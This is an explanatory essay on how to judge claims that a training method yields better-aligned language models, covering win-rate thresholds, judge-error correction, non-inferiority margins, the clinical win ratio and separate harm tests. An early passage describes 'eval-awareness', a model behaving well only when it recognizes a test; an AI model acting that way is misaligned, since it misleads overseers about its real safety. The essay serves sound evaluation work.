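Arena's safety test of 15 open-weight models does not use preference votes either. Arena ran each dangerous request five times in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with no internet connection, and other models graded whether the tested model had complied. Compliance rates ranged from 3.6% of runs for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, with an average of 15%. On average, models complied at least once in five attempts for 28.8% of requests, and M3.1 Flash did so for 68.3%. A benchmark that collects one response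 per prompt would miss many of these failures.

凤凰网 reports that Arena describes the results as a preview. No human user pressed the model further, and the test did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. The graders are also AI systems, so their errors can affect these results as they can affect win rates, although it is easier to check whether a model helped with a scam than to check which of two answers is better.

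OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) divides the work into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. Pairwise preference is not one of these methods. People's preferences can still shape the models through training, but the company uses other evidence to judge whether the training worked.

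These methods have their own weaknesses. OpenAI's account discusses whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use, and also "eval-awareness", when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would get a misleadingly good score. Votes from people with real tasks are less exposed to this problem, because their requests look like ordinary use. These votes are most informative about whether a model is useful to the people who vote. A test of dangerous requests would not reveal this, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

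## What win rate would justify the claim

No win rate alone proves that one training method aligns models better than another, but researchers still have to decide when a lead is large enough to publish or act on. The rules they use differ greatly in how often a model that is no better than its opponent would pass.

### Four rules in use

The loosest rule accepts any model that wins at least half of its comparisons. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, used this rule during training, and a new version replaced the current one if it won at least 100 of 200 games, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). A new version exactly as strong as the current one would pass 53% of the time, and one that wins only 47% of games in the long run would pass 22% of the time.

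*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) required a new Go network to win at least 55% of 400 games. A network only as strong as its opponent would pass this test 2.6% of the time. With the same threshold, it would pass 18% of the time over 100 games and 0.2% over 805. A high threshold also rejects real improvements. *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (2019) reports the strongest player with a threshold of 60%, while 70% made the program improve too slowly.

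The usual statistical rule requires the win rate's 95% confidence interval to lie above 50%. Arena uses a stricter rule for its rank spreads, under which two models' intervals must not overlap.

| Rule | Example | Chance that an equal model passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 100 of 200 games | 53% |
| Fixed five-point lead | 55% of 400 games | 2.6% |
| 95% interval above 50% | 53.5% of 805 prompts | 2.5% |
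| No overlap between two 95% intervals | Two leaderboard scores | 0.3% |

The last figure assumes that the two scores have independent errors of the same size.

The two interval rules keep false alarms rare at any sample size, but they set no minimum lead. With 50,000 prompts, a win rate of 50.5% would pass. All four rules also treat the judge's verdicts as correct, and they compare two checkpoints rather than two training methods.

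A loose rule can still be sensible for deciding what to try next. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The stricter rules they tested for keeping a rewrite did not lead to better final results. But the scores used for selection overstated those results. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions not used for selection, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 questions.

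Hu and Tang also give a formula for the lead that a single decision should require:

required lead = −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of the changes people try, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard error of the measurement. If the average new training recipe lowers the win rate by 2 points and s is also 2 points, the required lead is 1.6 points on 805 prompts and 6.3 points on 200. If the average change did no harm, any lead would be enough. The formula finds the best choice for a single decision, and a published claim needs stronger evidence than that.

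### The smallest difference that matters

Since a large enough sample can make any difference statistically significant, some researchers also require a minimum size. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends calling method A better than method B only if the result is both significant and meaningful, based on the probability that a training run of A outscores a training run of B. The result is significant if the whole confidence interval for that probability is above 50%, and meaningful if the interval's upper end is above 75%.

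This 75% is a share of training runs, not of prompts, and a small average difference between the methods can be enough to reach it. If each method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average difference of only 1.9 points is enough.

The paper compared this rule with two common ones in simulations. Comparing one run of each method produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Requiring a fixed lead in the average of 50 runs cut false positives to under 5% but missed about 90% of the improvements. The recommended rule produced false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the improvements.

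Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, uses a simpler rule. The interval for the difference must exclude zero, and the difference must be at least 2 points. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents, only 5 of the 45 pairs had a stable winner by this rule. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for testing all 45 pairs at once, no pair had one.

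Superiority by a margin is stricter, because the whole interval has to lie above the smallest difference that matters. If that difference is 2 points, the win rates needed are:

| Rule | 805 prompts | 8,050 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Interval above 50% | 53.5% | 51.1% |
| Interval above 50%, win rate at least 52% | 53.5% | 52.0% |
| Whole interval above 52% | 55.4% | 53.1% |

On 805 prompts, Huang's second condition has no effect because any statistically significant lead is already larger than 2 points. It can matter on larger benchmarks, where smaller leads can be significant.

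For Covid-19 vaccines, the US drug regulator (FDA) set both kinds of condition. The estimated reduction in cases had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of the interval had to be above 30%. It later dropped the 50% figure and asked for estimates that were "appropriately justified", according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*.

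Statistical methods cannot determine how large the margin should be. The *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, written for clinical trials, recommends a difference that at least one stakeholder group considers important or realistic. For a training method, that might be the smallest gain that users would notice or that would justify the cost of retraining.

### Showing that a model is not worse

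Claims about safety often take the form "the new method did no harm", and many papers support them with a difference that was not significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is equally consistent with a test that was too small. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still a draft, defines two better tests. With Δ for the largest acceptable difference, they are:

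- Non-inferiority: the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −Δ.
- Equivalence: the whole 95% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ.

A win rate measured on 805 prompts has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so no result could show that two models are equivalent to within 2 points. An evaluator would need about 6,600 prompts for an 80% chance of showing this, even if the models were exactly equal.

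A difference can be both real and too small to matter. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated a small model trained by reinforcement learning and a GPT-4o mini baseline on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but falls inside the paper's equivalence margin of ±0.25. This conclusion depends on using a 90% interval. A 95% interval, which the European guideline requires, would include zero and end almost exactly at the margin.

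Poor measurement makes these tests easier to pass but superiority harder to show. Suppose A's true win rate is only 40%, and the judge is right 60% of the time for both models. The observed win rate will then be about 48%. With 8,050 prompts, the lower bound of its confidence interval is 46.9%, so A would pass a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin even though its true win rate is ten points below 50%. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity", and its preferred check is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. Evaluators of language models could add a third model that they know to be worse. If the judge cannot tell that model apart from the others, its failure to find a difference between A and B is only weak evidence that they are similar.

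Repeated non-inferiority tests can also miss a slow decline, which the FDA calls "bio-creep". If each test allows a release to be one point worse than the last, the model could lose ten points over ten releases without failing a test. Comparing every release with the same early model would prevent this.

The European guideline strongly discourages setting the margin Δ after the results are in, because nobody can then show that the data did not influence the choice. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, added a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after its researchers had seen the outcomes, and labels the result exploratory. Researchers without a margin can report the smallest one their data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, which rule out large effects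 but do not establish equivalence.

### The win ratio in clinical trials

Cardiologists had to weigh frequency against severity before AI researchers did. Their trials often measured the time to a patient's first serious event, so a hospital stay counted as much as a death, and a death after a hospital stay did not count at all. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) outlined a method that puts the most serious outcome first, and the team published it in full in 2012.

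The method compares treated and untreated patients in pairs. If one patient in a pair died first, the other wins. If death does not decide the pair, the comparison moves on to hospital stays, and then perhaps to how the patients feel. The win ratio is the number of wins divided by the number of losses. This is the odds of winning with ties dropped, so a win ratio of 1.25 equals a win rate of 55.6% among the pairs that were not tied.

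Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that the win ratio ignores ties and weights wins at every level equally. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, answer the first objection by also reporting the win difference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. In one heart-failure trial, the win ratio was 1.25 but the win difference was only 1.9%, because most pairs tied. Pocock and colleagues reject giving ties half credit, as AI researchers usually do, because they think it adds little insight. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) uses the win difference to compare language models.

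The second objection is harder to answer. The TRILUMINATE trial tested a device for leaking heart valves and found a win ratio of 1.48. Pocock and colleagues break the result down by level:

| Outcome | Win difference |
|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | +0.8% |
| Hospital stays | −3.0% |
| Patients' reports of their own health | +14.4% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the reports of patients who knew which treatment they had received. Similarly, the DAPA-MI trial of a diabetes drug had a win ratio of 1.34 over seven ranked outcomes, but weight loss, the lowest-ranked, contributed the most. The drug made almost no difference to deaths.

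The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose judges compare responses from models A and B for harm first, and use general preference only to break ties. A wins 2% of comparisons on harm, loses 5% and ties 93%. If judges prefer A's response in 57% of the ties, A wins 55% of all comparisons and has a win ratio of 1.22, even though its response is more often the more harmful one. Putting harm first does not prevent this because harm decides only 7% of comparisons, so readers need separate results for harm and general preference.

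### A threshold for 805 prompts

Suppose a model trained with method A wins 57% of comparisons with a model trained with method B, across 805 prompts with no ties.

**Sampling error.** The 95% interval is 53.6% to 60.4%, so A passes the usual test comfortably.

**Judge errors.** Suppose the LLM judge is the uneven one from the section on judges, with 80% agreement where people prefer A and 70% where they prefer B. The correction then gives:

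(0.57 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 54%

The interval for this corrected figure runs from 47% to 61%, so A may not be ahead. With this judge, A would have an observed win rate of 55% even if the models were equal. To rule out equality, the whole interval around the observed rate must lie above 55%, which requires an observed rate of about 58.4%.

**Training runs.** A claim about the methods also has to allow for differences between training runs. Suppose that the researchers train three matched pairs of models, and that the observed win rate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging three pairs leaves a standard error of 2 / √3, or 1.2 points. Combined with the sampling error of 1.7 points, this gives:

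55% + 1.96 × √(1.7² + 1.2²) ≈ 59%

The corresponding true win rate is about 58%. A method with exactly that advantage would reach the threshold only half the time.

A judge that is equally accurate for both models lowers the bar considerably, and so do more prompts:

| Judge and training runs | 805 prompts | 8,050 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for A and 70% for B, one pair | 58.4% | 56.1% |
| 80% for A and 70% for B, three pairs | 59.1% | 57.5% |
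| 75% for both, one pair | 53.5% | 51.1% |
| 75% for both, three pairs | 54.1% | 52.5% |

With the uneven judge, adding prompts cannot bring the threshold below 55%. If the judge instead leaned towards B by the same amount, two equal models would produce an observed rate of 45%, and A's observed 57% would imply a true win rate of 74%. The 59% threshold therefore applies only to this example.

The calculation treats the prompts as independent, uses normal approximations throughout, and assumes that the spread between training runs is known to be 2 points. If the researchers had to estimate that spread from the three pairs alone, the threshold would rise to roughly 61%.

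It also treats the judge's accuracy as known. If accuracy were estimated from 200 human verdicts, half in favour of each model, the threshold would be about 62%. With 2,000 verdicts, it would be 59.5%. To limit this added uncertainty, Lee and colleagues start with about ten human labels of each kind, then collect more of the kind that narrows the interval most. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing accuracy estimates across models instead of collecting new labels needs justification, and that in a near tie even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner.

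Finally, the threshold only rules out equality. If a true win rate must be at least 52% to matter, the threshold rises by another point, to about 60%.

### What each claim needs

"This checkpoint is preferred" is the easiest claim to support. It requires a named opponent, judge and prompt set, and an interval for the win rate that stays above 50% after any correction for the judge's errors. If the researchers chose the checkpoint from several, the interval has to come from prompts they did not use for the choice. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* reports win rates based on uncorrected verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini, so they can show only which checkpoint that judge prefers. The responses were generated by always taking the most probable next word, which removes randomness from the responses but not from training.

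The claim "this method yields preferred models" requires matched training runs with equal tuning, and an uncertainty interval that includes the variation between those runs. In the example, a 59% win rate over three pairs of runs would be enough to support the claim for models of that size trained on that data. A broader claim would also require runs with other starting models and data.

The claim "This method yields better aligned models" requires both a preference gain of that kind and direct tests of honesty and harm. The gain counts as evidence of better alignment only if the model has not become less honest or more harmful.

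Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, show why the direct tests are necessary even when the judges are experts. They analysed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. The clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B overall, but 18% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't reliably show which model is safer. They show that a model can have a high preference score and still fail often, and Elhassan and colleagues recommend reporting failure rates separately.

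Each direct test needs a limit, set in advance, on how much worse the new method's models may be. Suppose the old method's models respond harmfully to 2% of dangerous requests, and the limit is an increase of one percentage point. With 200 requests per model, the margin of error for the difference is 2.7 points, so the harmful response rate could more than double without a statistically significant result. If the two methods are equally safe, it takes about 3,100 requests per model to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below one point.

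A limit of one point would still allow 50% more harmful responses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the responses could lead to. The European guideline does not let drug companies justify a looser margin by citing advantages they expect in other areas. By the same reasoning, a developer could not justify a looser limit on harm by showing that users prefer the new model.

A limit on the average is not enough either. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) notes that a model can meet such a limit while getting much worse on a small share of prompts, if many easy prompts offset them. A second limit, on the share of prompts with severe failures, would cover this case.

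The full claim requires the model to pass every test, so the researchers don't need to make each test stricter to allow for multiple testing. But a good method with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only about half the time.

### The objection from small studies

Few university groups can afford several matched training runs, thousands of human verdicts and thousands of dangerous requests. If journals required all of this, many useful ideas would go unpublished. Strict rules also miss real progress, and requiring a fixed lead has a 90% miss rate. Small improvements can add up, but a field that published only win rates above 59% would leave out most of them and tend to exaggerate the rest.

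These are good reasons not to use such a threshold to decide what gets published, but weaker reasons to relax the standard for a particular claim, because a small study can claim less. When a trial cannot feasibly be large enough, the European Medicines Agency likewise tells companies to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate the effect, not to pick whatever margin they can achieve. A group with one training run could report that GPT-4.1-mini preferred the group's checkpoint on 57% of 805 prompts, with an interval of 53.6% to 60.4%, and state that it had not corrected for judge errors or tested for harm. Other groups could then repeat the training and combine the results.

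The right design also makes results more reliable on a small budget. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* recommends tuning a method once and then varying everything else between runs, including the starting values, data order and test examples. In its experiments, this took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for repeating the tuning each time, and was more reliable than varying only the starting values. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about six points.

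The weaker claim has to appear in the title and abstract too. A title with "better alignment" in it still makes the stronger claim, even if the results section reports only one checkpoint's win rate.
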